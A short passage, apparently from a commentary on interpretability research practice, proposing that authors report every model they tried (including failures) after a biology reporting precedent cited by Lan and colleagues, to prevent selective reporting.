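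Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, which has minimal reporting rules for one kind of gene-expression experiment. A comparable rule for interpretability could ask authors to list every model they tried, including the ones where the finding failed. This would add almost no work. It would also remove a weakness of requiring a fixed minimum number of models, which a team could meet by trying six and reporting only the three that worked.
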